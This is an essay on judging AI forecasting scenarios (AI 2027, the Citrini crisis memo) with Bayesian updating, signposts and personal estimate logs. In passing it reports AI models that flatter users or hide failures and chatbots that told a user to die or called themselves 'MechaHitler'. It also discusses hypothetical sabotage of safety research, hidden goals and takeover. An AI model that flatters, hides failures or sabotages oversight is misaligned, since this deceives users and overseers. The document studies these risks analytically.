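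Suppose a reader gives a fast scenario a 20 per cent chance and a gradual one the other 80. Coding agents have a 90 per cent chance of improving over the next year if the fast scenario is right, and an 80 per cent chance if the gradual one is. If the agents do improve, the likelihood ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.8, or 1.125. The odds on the fast scenario rise from 1:4 to 1.125:4, which is a probability of about 22 per cent. The reader has learned almost nothing about which scenario is right, because improvement was likely under both.

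Some predictions appear only in the fast scenario, such as AI speeding up a company's research by 70 per cent within two years. Suppose this has a 60 per cent chance in the fast scenario and a 10 per cent chance in the gradual one. If it happens, the likelihood ratio is 6, and the reader's probability for the fast scenario rises from 20 per cent to 60. If it doesn't, the ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.9, and the probability falls from 20 per cent to 10.

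A long list of hits can mislead because the hits may share a cause. Better coding agents, higher revenue and bigger data centres all tend to follow if companies keep spending, so ten such hits may provide little more evidence than one. If ten shared predictions were independent, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.125, they would together raise a probability of 20 per cent to 45 per cent.

Rival forecasters share more predictions than their arguments suggest. Lunt, a sceptic, expects that AI will not outperform most coders or AI researchers at the end of 2027. Lifland replied that he agreed with most of Lunt's list of predictions as a median case, because the timeline in *AI 2027* was faster than his own median. If 2027 ends the way Lunt expects, that will be strong evidence against the dates in *AI 2027* but hardly any evidence against Lifland's wider views.

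The blog Second Thoughts argued that people who expect an explosion and people who expect something messier don't disagree about events before very advanced AI arrives. Lifland objected that some evidence would separate them earlier, and the blogger changed the text to say they don't disagree *much*. Benchmark scores are hard to use as such evidence. As Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* points out, someone can expect scores to rise rapidly and still think human-level AI is far off, because they doubt that the scores mean much. Epoch gives this as a crucial difference between Lifland and the startup Mechanize. Scores still help somewhat to tell the camps apart, since forecasters who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict higher ones.

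### How the team graded its own story

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) compares the scenario's 2025 chapters with what happened. For each quantitative prediction, it estimates a *pace of progress*, where 1 means the measure moved as fast as in the scenario and 0.5 means half as fast.

| Measure | In the story | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs | 85% by mid-2025, up from 72% | 74.5% |
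| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 |
| Computing power | Rapid growth | Mostly on pace, except perhaps the largest training run |
| How much AI speeds up AI software research | Already noticeable in early 2025 | Well behind |

Forecasters in a separate survey made some of the same errors. They overestimated the SWE-bench score for the end of 2025 (88 per cent, against an actual 81) and underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by a factor of about two. Errors that nearly everyone made do little to distinguish *AI 2027* from its rivals.

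Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that overall progress had run at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. The figure depends on how they averaged the 15 numerical predictions. A plain average gives 75 per cent and the median is 84, but seven of the predictions concerned computing power, which they thought mattered less than what AI could do with it. They therefore combined the predictions by category, which lowered the result to 58 to 66 per cent.

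In the story, AI goes from automating coding to superintelligence during 2027, roughly 21 to 32 months after publication. At 65 per cent of the story's pace, this would take place 32 to 49 months after publication, between late 2027 and mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expected computing power and staff numbers to grow more slowly, which moved the period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

In July 2026 they added a note that the pace now looked more like 75 per cent. By then OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue had grown further, and Lifland told Second Thoughts that valuations, which he had graded at 44 per cent of the predicted pace, were back on trend. In August, Lifland and colleagues gave a range of 70 to 90 per cent, depending on which measures they used and how they averaged them. They had also dropped some old predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, which contained the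 SWE-bench miss. Dropping expired predictions is defensible, but it means the February and August figures don't cover the same set of predictions.

Most of the story's descriptions held up as well. According to *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, companies advertised agents as personal assistants in 2025, and few people used them. Coding agents started to work more like employees, but not especially through Slack or Teams, which the story had described them using. Lifland and Kokotajlo put the leading company's advantage at no more than two months, while the story had put it at three to nine. They gave themselves little credit for correctly describing how companies train models to follow written rules, because companies already did that when the story came out.

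The results for 2026 were more mixed. The team called its early-2026 chapter, on the automation of coding, "very on-point". The mid-2026 chapter, "China Wakes Up", was less accurate. It describes the Chinese government consolidating the country's AI projects and making computing power a priority, but the team saw no sign of this. The team's largest numerical error was about public attention. The survey it had chosen showed no increase in how much AI mattered to people. The team suspected the survey was a poor measure, because AI seemed much more prominent to them than a year earlier. A commenter replied that their impression came from an unusual circle of people, and one team member accepted that outsiders should trust the survey more.

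The obvious weakness is that the authors graded their own predictions. They chose the measures and, where no measurement existed, estimated the answer themselves. On one measure, the time horizon at 80 per cent reliability, the pace was 1.04 against a central run of their 2025 model but 0.66 against the curve they had published, which contained an error. A critic could fairly hold them to the published curve. Still, they put every prediction in a public spreadsheet, and an outsider's assessment was more favourable than theirs. *Checking in on AI-2027* found that the story's predictions for August 2025 had essentially come true by the end of September, which is five months' progress in six, or a pace of 83 per cent.

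### Behind on benchmarks, ahead on acceleration

On 10 November 2026 Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI-driven acceleration was five months ahead of the story. They based this on the speed-up of 1.7 they had inferred from METR's work at Anthropic. The story doesn't reach that level until about spring 2027.

Nine months earlier, a closely related measure had received the worst grade: the team estimated that *uplift*, the amount by which AI speeds up AI software research, was moving at only 17 per cent of the predicted pace. Second Thoughts read this as a sign that the most important part of the forecast was failing. Kokotajlo answered that the team had mostly changed its mind about the starting point. To use invented numbers, suppose the scenario has uplift rising from 1.3 to 1.5 during 2025, and the team later decides that it rose from 1.1 to 1.3. The increase is the same size, but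 measured from the scenario's starting point, there has been no progress.

A scenario can be behind and ahead at the same time because the measures have different starting points, cover different months and describe different things. The February grade averaged benchmarks, money and computing power across the industry, while the November figure describes the overall pace of research at one company.

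Another possible reason is that the team's method of converting a pace into a date assumes that events are following the scenario at a different speed. If they were, the acceleration of research should be late along with everything else. METR's estimate suggests it isn't, so either the estimate is too high or AI can speed up research at a lower level of capability than the team assumed. In the second case, the 65 per cent figure is the wrong measure to take reassurance from.

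The 1.7 figure is also uncertain enough that the five-month lead could disappear. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought the team was right to expect faster progress but worried that some people were now treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. He put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher that year at somewhat under 50 per cent.

Other companies' data point the opposite way. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses figures that OpenAI and Google released about the tasks AI completes inside the companies. At 80 per cent reliability, *AI 2027* implied task lengths more than 110 times as long as the real ones. Naam's ratios imply that AI could reliably handle tasks that take a person about 12 minutes at OpenAI and about 9 minutes at Google. The comparison is a little unfair to *AI 2027*, because its curve describes tidy test tasks rather than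 everyday work, and some everyday tasks may be impossible for anyone. But the scenario's plot depends on AI doing real research, so real work is the better test. Naam discusses the objection that Anthropic may be far ahead of the others, but Anthropic's redactions to METR's report make that hard to check.

### Which parts of the story events have tested

An overall grade hides the fact that events have tested some parts of *AI 2027* much more than others.

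| Part of the story | Tested by December 2026 | Not yet tested |
|---|---|---|
| Pace of capability | Benchmarks, revenue, computing power, early automation of coding | Full automation of research, and the rise to superintelligence within about a year |
| Companies and governments | A close race between companies (closer than in the story); China's consolidation of its AI projects (hasn't happened) | Theft of the leading model, the vote on slowing down, governments handing decisions to AI |
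| Loss of control | Some early signs, such as models that flatter users or hide failures | Lasting goals that conflict with people's, sabotage of safety research, takeover |

Nearly all the good grades are in the top row. One commenter on Second Thoughts complained that *AI 2027* is really two stories, one in which life goes on more or less normally until early 2027 and another in which AI suddenly takes over most office work. Being right about the first is only weak evidence for the second, because many people who reject the later chapters expected the earlier ones.

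One untested assumption can make an otherwise accurate forecast wrong. A commenter on the team's grading post quoted Scott Alexander's review of older models by Ajeya Cotra and Tom Davidson, which forecast AI from trends in computing power. The models came close on how much companies would spend and how cheap computing would become. But they assumed algorithms would improve by 30 per cent a year, and the true figure was about 200 per cent, which was enough to ruin the estimate. Someone who checked only spending and chip prices would have had no reason to doubt the forecast.

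Predictions about loss of control are the hardest to grade. The team predicted that in 2025 no model would misbehave in ordinary use as badly as some had in 2023 and 2024, when, for example, Google's Gemini told a user to die. Then Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, called itself "MechaHitler". Users had partly provoked it, so the team couldn't decide whether this counted against their prediction. Another commenter observed that no one can grade the claim "the model was aligned" until a model goes badly wrong.

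### Remembered and forgotten scenarios

Kokotajlo's reputation rests partly on his 2021 essay, *What 2026 Looks Like*. When Alexander introduced *AI 2027* on Astral Codex Ten, he wrote that Kokotajlo "got it all right," then listed some exceptions. More than a year before ChatGPT, Kokotajlo described training runs costing $100 million, American limits on chip exports, and models that write notes to themselves before answering.

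Kokotajlo also got a good deal wrong. In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, an interview with Collier (2026), he agreed that he had overestimated how fast companies could build chip factories. He had expected a flood of AI propaganda and an internet split into separate political camps, and he thinks he basically missed on both. He expected developers to create agents by training language models on games such as Diplomacy, but they used coding, mathematics and web research. He also underestimated some things. He predicted that hundreds of millions of people would talk to chatbots, and the real number is over a billion. He said he "kind of got lucky" with the exact years.

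Kokotajlo's earlier essay is still impressive, but readers heard of it because it came close. Suppose 200 people write five-year scenarios. Ten have real insight and a 30 per cent chance each of getting close, while the other 190 have a 2 per cent chance each through luck. On average, about three insightful writers and four lucky ones succeed. A reader who hears only about the successes therefore has a 44 per cent chance of having found an insightful writer. That is far better than the 5 per cent chance from picking a writer at random, but it isn't proof of insight. *AI 2027* is a fairer test of Kokotajlo's judgement than the essay that made him known, because it attracted attention before anyone knew the results.

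Hardly anyone remembers the other scenarios. One blogger wrote a timeline for 2022 to 2025 and later graded it in *Grading my 2022 predictions for 2025* (2025). The first prediction was that a post written by AI would get at least 30 upvotes on the forum LessWrong in 2022, and the blogger gave it "probably D". Kokotajlo had made a similar prediction with a threshold of 100 and doesn't think it came true either, but that miss didn't harm his reputation.

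Collections of failures are just as selective. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks what it calls the loudest predictions. By August 2026 it had settled five, of which only one, that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, had come true. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) accepts only forecasts that failed or are still open, so its success rate is zero by design. It begins with Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who said in 1958 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, when in fact it took 39. Anyone who relied on this archive would conclude that people always expect too much of AI, but Todd found that most recent forecasters had expected too little.

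A fair record would select scenarios by a rule that ignores how they turned out, such as including every 2021 post on a given forum that made predictions with dates spanning several years. It would include sceptical scenarios and forecasts that expected slower progress than occurred. For each prediction, it would give the original wording, any probability the author attached, what other informed people expected at the time, and who graded it. If a prediction came true late, the record would say so and give the length of the delay.

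A good comparison would also keep unsettled predictions separate from settled ones. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard*, which grades Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay, does this well. It lists a government AGI project by 2027 or 2028 as open, and it doesn't count Aschenbrenner's revenue forecast as a success despite favourable headlines, because revenue was still behind the forecast. Even careful grades go out of date quickly. The scorecard appeared in June 2026, and the combined annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic passed $100 billion the next month.

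### Choosing signposts in advance

Readers can avoid much of this argument by choosing *signposts* before they know the results. Signposts are observable events with dates that rival scenarios predict differently. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027* shows why they are needed. Anthropic had made a bold prediction, but it was too vague to score and came with no milestones. Redwood's researcher gave the company some credit for predicting anything, then tried to define the claim precisely enough that it could be proved wrong, and set out what would have to happen before it came true.

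*AI 2027* and its critics already supply some good signposts. In the story, people can use AI to make a game of 2025 quality in a month by July 2027, and Lunt has written that this won't happen. Another signpost, based on Naam's data, is whether AI at OpenAI goes from reliably handling 12 minutes of work to two hours by December 2027. That takes about 3.3 doublings. Starting in autumn 2026, it would take a year at METR's recent rate of 3.6 months per doubling and nearly two years at the older rate of seven months, so the deadline falls between the two.

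The probabilities in this table are invented, and each reader should replace them:

| Signpost | Chance if fast | Chance if gradual | Ratio if it happens | Ratio if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies' revenue is higher in December 2027 than a year earlier | 97% | 95% | 1.02 | 0.6 |
| A small team makes a game of 2025 quality in a month, by July 2027 | 50% | 10% | 5 | 0.56 |
| AI at OpenAI reliably handles two-hour tasks by December 2027 | 70% | 20% | 3.5 | 0.38 |
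| Outside investigators find an AI speed-up of at least 1.7 at a second company, by June 2027 | 60% | 15% | 4 | 0.47 |

The revenue signpost is easy to check, though it gives almost no support to either side. The other three are much more informative, but they share causes, so a reader who saw all three happen shouldn't multiply 5, 3.5 and 4 as if the signposts were independent.

A signpost's wording needs as much care as its date. Anthropic's safety policy defines dramatic acceleration as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI as the plausible cause. In early November 2026 the company told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. After reading METR's report, Cotra (2026) concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had already crossed it. A good signpost therefore names the measure, the source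 and the person who will decide whether it has been met, and includes a fallback in case the company stops publishing the data.

It also helps to write down what result would count against a scenario. In August 2025 Greenblatt considered the argument that progress that year would be extremely fast. He thought that if the argument were right, AI might by then have had a time horizon of about eight hours. The actual horizon was shorter, so he came to expect AGI later, even though progress had still been faster than the historical rate. Without that number, he could easily have read the same progress as support for the argument.

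Signposts for loss of control are the hardest to find, because AI that hides its goals well would look much like AI with no hidden goals. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that today's leading models have dangerous hidden goals, and outside investigators will spend 2027 looking for deliberate sabotage by these models. The investigators have a 20 per cent chance of finding sabotage if the models have such goals, and a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm if they don't. A reported finding would raise the reader's estimate to 50 per cent, while a year without one would lower it only to 17 per cent.

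## Recording one's own estimates before and after reading

Readers can also score their own estimates against events, provided they wrote the estimates down. Memory is a poor substitute for a written record, as the study of soft-drink habits showed.

### What to write down

Before opening the scenario, the reader writes five to ten questions and estimates a probability for each. The title and a one-line description are usually enough to choose the questions. Each question needs a date, a measure and a source that will settle it.

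About half the questions should have answers within a year, because a question about 2040 gives no feedback until it is too late to help. The best near-term questions concern the first steps of the scenario, since their answers are also evidence about the later steps. The remaining questions cover the distant outcomes the reader cares about.

One question should be unrelated to the story, to serve as a rough control. The Harvard survey had no such control. If the reader's estimate for a Moon landing moves by 5 points in a week when they learned nothing about rockets, a 5-point change in their AI estimates means very little.

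After finishing the story, the reader answers every question again without looking at their first answers. They then compare the two sets and write one line about each change, naming the new fact or argument behind it or admitting that they can't name one. They repeat this after a week and after a month, because a story's influence can grow after the reader finishes it.

When a question closes, the reader calculates a Brier score for each of their estimates to see whether reading the story brought them closer to the truth or further from it. A few answers are weak evidence, because even correct estimates can look wrong by chance. If a reader correctly gives each of ten unrelated events a 20 per cent chance, four or more will still happen about 12 per cent of the time, and the estimates will look too low.

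### A rise the reader can see coming

Readers can make the first check before they start reading. Their current probability should equal the average of the probabilities they might hold afterward, weighted by how likely each one is.

Suppose a reader gives some outcome a 10 per cent chance. They think there is a 20 per cent chance that the scenario contains a strong new argument, which would raise their estimate to 30. If it doesn't, they expect to stay at 10. The average is:

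0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 10 = 14 per cent

These expectations contradict the estimate of 10. The reader could move to 14 now. Or, if 10 is right, a story without a strong argument should lower their estimate to 5, because 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 5 = 10. Few people lower an estimate after reading a weak scenario, so this downward correction is easy to forget.

Someone who is sure that a scenario will raise their estimate should ask why. If they expect it to contain good evidence, they already know roughly what that evidence will show and should raise the estimate now. If they expect the writing to sway them, their current estimate is fine, and the one they record after reading will be too high.

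The rule allows an estimate to drift in a direction that looks predictable. If a reader gives a crash a 10 per cent chance of happening within two years, and a year passes without one, the estimate should fall to about 5 per cent. The reader can foresee this fall as the most likely result. The small chance of a crash, which would raise the estimate to 100 per cent, offsets it.

### When estimates move too much

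The second check needs several estimates for the same question. It comes from *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2021). The idea is that people who keep changing their minds for good reasons should, on average, become more certain. *Movement* is the sum of the squared changes in the estimate. *Uncertainty* is p(1 − p), where p is the current estimate, and it is largest at 50 per cent and zero at 0 or 100. For someone who updates rationally, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

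The proof is short. If an estimate goes from p to q, the movement minus the fall in uncertainty is:

(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (q − p)(1 − 2p)

The average of q is p by the first check, so q − p averages zero, and so does the whole expression.

The 2019 version of Augenblick and Rabin's paper illustrates the result with the probability that two tosses of a fair coin both land heads. The probability starts at 25 per cent, so uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75 = 3/16. If the first toss is tails, the probability drops to zero and movement is 1/16. If it is heads, the probability rises to 50 per cent and then goes to 0 or 100, so movement is 5/16. Each case happens half the time, so the average movement is 3/16.

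Now suppose a reader alternates between AI scenarios and rebuttals, and their estimate of some disaster goes from 10 per cent to 35, 15, 30 and finally 12. Movement is:

0.25² + 0.20² + 0.15² + 0.18² = 0.157

After the reader has changed their mind four times, their uncertainty has risen slightly, by 0.016, from 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.090 to 0.12 × 0.88 = 0.106.

One path like this doesn't show that a reader is irrational. A rational reader who starts at 10 per cent has only 0.09 of uncertainty to lose, so their movement can't average more than 0.09. It could still reach 0.157 or more in up to 57 per cent of cases, since 0.09 ÷ 0.157 = 0.57. By the same arithmetic, a single path would need movement of 1.8, or about 29 swings of 25 points each, to have a less than one-in-twenty chance of coming from a rational reader.

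Twenty such paths would be much stronger evidence of overreaction. Their total movement would be about 3.1, just above the minimum of 3 that Augenblick and Rabin recommend for a simple statistical test, while total uncertainty would have risen by about 0.3. The twenty questions would have to be fairly independent, because if one frightening story pushes up twenty estimates about AI together, they amount to far fewer than twenty paths.

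Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than 3,000 forecasters and nearly 300 events, partly with data from the IARPA tournament. On average, the forecasters' estimates moved 20 per cent more than the fall in uncertainty justified. People who moved a lot on one question tended to move a lot on others, which suggests that a reader could find a lasting habit in their own log. Prices on the betting exchange Betfair came close to passing the test once the researchers removed very brief fluctuations.

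Too little movement can also be a fault, and the test is bad at detecting it in one person. Someone who answers 10 per cent every month for ten years passes without having learned anything, because their estimate never moves and their uncertainty never falls.

Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found in an experiment and in betting and financial markets that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence. A new scenario is usually weak evidence, while a good measurement of what AI can do may be strong. A reader could overreact to the scenario and underreact to the measurement, so it helps to record which kind of evidence prompted each change in an estimate.

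### Arguing for a different outcome

Both checks can reveal a problem without correcting it. The best-studied correction is to argue for a different outcome. In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) tested this in two experiments, one on how people judge new evidence about social issues and one on how they test their impressions of someone's personality. Prompting people to consider the opposite reduced bias more than telling them to be as fair and unbiased as possible, which is the instruction a reader follows by simply resolving to keep an open mind.

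In *Multiple Explanation*, Hirt and Markman (1995) found that explaining an alternative can counter the effect of a first explanation even when the alternative isn't its exact opposite. They gave students balanced information about two firefighters and asked some of them to explain why willingness to take risks might make someone better at the job. These students estimated a correlation of 0.65 between risk-taking and success, compared with 0.32 among students who had explained nothing. Students who then explained either a negative relationship or no relationship gave estimates close to 0.32.

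In another of their experiments, 115 baseball fans read about the seven teams competing for a divisional title in 1993. Some then explained how the Montreal Expos might have won it, and some of those also explained a win by a second team:

| Wins that participants explained | Average chance they gave the Expos |
|---|---|
| None | 46% |
| Expos | 69% |
| Expos, then St. Louis Cardinals | 45% |
| Expos, then Chicago Cubs | 51% |
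| Expos, then a team they chose themselves | 45% |
| Expos, then Florida Marlins | 64% |

The Marlins were a new team that nobody expected to do well, and explaining their victory hardly helped. Hirt and Markman concluded that a second explanation works only if people find it plausible, because only then does it make them realise that other results are possible too. For the same reason, a reader who answers an alarming AI story by imagining that everyone gives up computers is unlikely to find the exercise helpful.

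An estimate that returns to the control group's figure isn't necessarily accurate. That group ranked the Philadelphia Phillies slightly above the Expos on average. If they gave the Phillies about 46 per cent, as they did the Expos, they left only 8 per cent for the other five teams. Hirt and Markman asked only for the probability of an Expos win, so participants didn't have to make their estimates for all seven teams add up to 100 per cent.

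Later experiments have mostly supported the method for numerical estimates. A scenario's figures can act as *anchors*, numbers that pull people's estimates towards them even when the numbers are irrelevant. *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect* (Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer, 2000) found that this pull weakened when people thought of reasons why the anchor was wrong. *Designing to Debias* (Nagtegaal, Tummers and colleagues, 2020) tested a quick online version on 1,221 British public managers and employees, who set a deadline for answering emails and rated an employee's performance. Giving two reasons against the anchor weakened its effect by an amount that depended on the context.

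But a more recent preregistered experiment found little evidence that considering the opposite stopped people from choosing material they already agreed with or from judging it more favorably. The evidence therefore better supports using the technique to adjust a particular estimate than to correct one-sided reading.

Listing more alternatives doesn't always help. In *When debiasing backfires*, Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002) asked people to list either two or ten ways a past event could have turned out differently. Listing ten felt difficult and made people more inclined to think the actual result had been foreseeable. They seem to have taken the difficulty as a sign that there were few other possibilities.

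These results suggest that after finishing a scenario and recording new estimates, the reader could write one rival scenario, or at most two, and then estimate again. The rival should start from the same facts, end on the same date and be plausible enough to defend to a friend. It should also be about as detailed as the original, so if the original has five dated events and describes a family losing its home, the rival should have five dated events and describe what happens to a family. None of these experiments tested whether equal detail matters, but people find concrete futures easier to picture, so a one-line alternative is unlikely to affect the reader's estimates as much as a long story does.

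Writing a rival scenario can lead readers to overestimate the probability of both futures, as happened with the experts Tetlock studied. Readers should therefore put their new probabilities on one list, include a category for all other outcomes, and make the total 100 per cent.

### The Citrini scenario

On Sunday 22 February 2026, Citrini Research, a small investment research firm, published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, written as a memo to investors from June 2028. The idea came from Alap Shah, who asked what would happen if optimism about AI proved correct and that was bad for the economy. Citrini called the memo "a scenario, not a prediction" and said it wanted to model a possibility others had neglected.

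The story has five main steps:

1. AI becomes good enough to do much of the work in offices, and companies start laying people off in early 2026.
2. The layoffs raise profits, and share prices climb until October 2026.
3. People who have lost well-paid jobs spend less. Companies respond to weaker sales by cutting more staff and buying more AI.
4. Borrowers who relied on those salaries struggle to repay their loans, and the downturn becomes a financial crisis.
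5. By June 2028, in *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, American unemployment is 10.2 per cent and the S&P 500 share index is 38 per cent below its peak.

Share prices fell in the days after publication. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that this might be the first market dip "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction". The fall is weak evidence about whether the story will come true. Investors may have found the argument convincing, but they may also have sold because they expected others to.

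The best-known rebuttal came within days from Citadel Securities, a large trading firm. *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the firm blamed the memo on ignorance of basic macroeconomics. The general economic objection is to the third step. When a company replaces a salary with cheaper software, the savings can go to customers as lower prices, to shareholders as profit, or into new investment, and most of that money is eventually spent. Governments and central banks can also cut taxes or interest rates when demand falls. On this view, AI could put many people out of work in particular jobs without causing a collapse in total spending.

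That objection also rests on assumptions that may be wrong. Shareholders may save more of the money than the employees would have, governments may react late, and prices may be slow to fall. Genre and Parpais, writing for the Banque de France, report a survey of some 7,000 French firms in early 2026. The firms expected AI to raise productivity and modestly reduce employment over three years, but they didn't expect to cut their selling prices significantly. The survey covers one country and records expectations rather than results, but it is consistent with part of Citrini's argument. The disagreement depends on whether spending by those who gain from AI, together with help from governments, would replace lost wages quickly enough.

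### One reader's log

Prediction markets have given people a way to score the Citrini scenario. Octagon AI's *Will the Citrini scenario happen?* explains that they count it as having happened if at least three of five economic conditions are met before July 2028. These include unemployment above 10 per cent and a fall of more than 30 per cent in the S&P 500. Both make good questions, but neither is about AI. A banking crisis could cause both, and so could a crash that began because AI had disappointed investors, which is almost the opposite of Citrini's story. A log therefore needs a separate question about the cause.

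Here is a log for an imaginary reader who opened the memo in late February 2026. All the percentages are invented:

| Question | Before | Just after | After writing a rival | A month later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. The next Stanford payroll study shows a wider employment gap for young workers in AI-exposed jobs | 60 | 75 | 70 | 70 |
| B. Unemployment among recent American graduates jumps in summer 2026 | 20 | 45 | 30 | 30 |
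| C. American unemployment passes 10% before July 2028 | 3 | 15 | 6 | 5 |
| D. The S&P 500 falls more than 30% from a peak before July 2028 | 15 | 30 | 20 | 18 |
| E. Both C and D happen, mainly because AI replaces office workers | 1 | 12 | 3 | 3 |
| F. A third of today's office jobs have gone by 2035 | 18 | 35 | 25 | 22 |
| Control: people land on the Moon again before 2030 | 40 | 45 | 40 | 42 |

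Just after reading the memo, the reader's estimate for E was twelve times its earlier value. The reader noted one good reason for the change: they had never considered that layoffs could hurt the companies making them by leaving customers with less to spend. The only other causes they could name were the memo's convincing tone and exact figures.

The reader's rival memo was also dated June 2028. In it, companies stop hiring junior staff but keep most experienced people. Legal and accounting fees fall in 2027, and small firms that could not afford a lawyer before start using one. A 24-year-old who trained as a paralegal takes a worse-paid job organising home visits for a care company. Unemployment reaches 5.5 per cent, share prices barely change, and the government argues about student debt. Nothing collapses, though many people have reason to be angry. After writing the memo, the reader cut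 their estimate for E from 12 per cent to 3 per cent.

The reader's estimates on the six AI questions had a total movement of 0.23 over the month, and their combined uncertainty rose by 0.10. This pattern fits someone who overreacted and then partly recovered. But one memo moved all six estimates, so they are closer to one piece of evidence about the reader than to six.

### What the employment figures change

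By December 2026 the reader can settle A and B. The source for A is Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen's *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), which summarises their revised paper, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2026). The full paper uses payroll records covering millions of American workers up to June 2026. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 per cent in the jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 per cent in less exposed ones. Young people's employment in the most exposed jobs was therefore about 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). The same measure was 15 per cent with data to July 2025, so A came true.

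*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) provides the answer to B. Unemployment among recent graduates did not jump in June, July or August 2026 compared with earlier summers. It also did not rise significantly relative to unemployment among older graduates or young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but weren't counted as unemployed raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but this broader rate also showed no significant increase that summer.

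The Brier score adds the squared errors for both "yes" and "no", so before reading the reader scores 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32 on A and 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08 on B, an average of 0.20. The average is 0.27 just after reading and 0.18, the best of the three, a month later. Reading the memo improved the estimate for A but worsened the one for B. Two questions are far too few to show that the exercise worked.

Both studies can be right, though they may seem to conflict. Young people who don't get an office job may go back to college, stop looking or find other work, and employment in less exposed jobs did grow. The studies also cover different groups, since many 22- to 25-year-olds aren't recent graduates.

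Researchers disagree about whether AI caused the gap. Iscenko and Millet (2026) argued in January that an early effect of AI was not the most plausible explanation. Brynjolfsson and colleagues have since reported that the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and that it remains when they exclude technology firms and computer jobs. But they don't present these findings as proof that AI is responsible. They say that the gap shrinks when they account for education, that some of the trends began before AI was widely used, and that the gap is larger in their payroll data than in national surveys.

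Which workers are affected matters more for Citrini's story. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no widespread displacement and no comparable gap among experienced workers. Companies seem to have hired fewer young people rather than dismissed more of them. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, reports the same split in customer service, where employment was stable or growing for older workers but fell for young ones. Citrini's third step depends on well-paid people losing salaries that support mortgages and a lot of spending. A 23-year-old who never gets a first office job is also harmed, but has no such salary to lose.

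The figures should therefore lower the estimate for E. Suppose there was a 30 per cent chance of seeing so little displacement by mid-2026 if Citrini's crisis was on schedule, and a 90 per cent chance if it wasn't. The likelihood ratio is one-third, which takes the odds from 3:97 to 1:97 and the estimate from 3 per cent to about 1 per cent. The 30 per cent allows for the possibility that layoffs start late and then spread quickly.

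| Question | A month after reading | December 2026 | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| C. Unemployment above 10% | 5 | 3 | Less time left, and no sign of mass layoffs |
| D. S&P 500 falls more than 30% | 18 | 13 | Less time left |
| E. C and D, mainly because of AI | 3 | 1 | Experienced workers have mostly kept their jobs |
| F. A third of office jobs gone by 2035 | 22 | 25 | The gap for young workers is widening |

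The employment studies provide almost no evidence about D, which could happen for many reasons. About 70 per cent of the period remained in December, so the reader cut the estimate for D by 30 per cent. The reader raised the estimate for F by 3 points, because a gradual squeeze on junior jobs is one way for office work to shrink over a decade. But the Moon estimate had changed by 5 points for no reason, so the reader might as well have left F alone.

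*Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), from the French Treasury (DG Trésor), explains that AI can replace people but can also increase demand for labour by making workers more productive. It concludes that research can't yet determine the total effect on employment, because too little time has passed and firms' use of AI remains modest. That is a reason to keep F well away from both zero and 100 per cent, and it applies equally to a reader who began with Citadel's rebuttal and has put F at 2 per cent.

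### What the log costs

Writing the questions, reading the memo carefully and composing a rival could easily take an evening, and the later rounds take more time. That is too long to spend on every scenario, so the full exercise makes most sense for one that could change a decision, such as what to study or where to put savings. For other scenarios, three questions and a one-paragraph rival would keep much of the benefit.

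The numbers can also look more exact than they are. Few people could explain why they chose 12 per cent rather than 14, and readers who log such figures may be tempted to use them in calculations that need more precision than they have. Rounding to a short list of values, such as 1, 3, 5, 10, 20 and 30 per cent, helps. According to Augenblick and Rabin, modest rounding hardly affects the movement test, although very large errors exaggerate how much a reader overreacts. Readers may also feel they have to defend an estimate once they have written it down, so it may be wise to keep the log private.

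The evidence for keeping such a log is indirect. Hirt and Markman's participants gave their final estimates in the same session as their explanations, and the IARPA forecasters got answers within months. Sellier and colleagues (2019) found that training against bias improved people's decisions outside the training, but the training used games with personal feedback and a lot of practice. A log can provide feedback on an estimate of next summer's graduate unemployment, but readers would have to wait until 2035 for feedback on an estimate about that year. None of these studies tested whether getting better at short-range questions makes people better at long-range ones.
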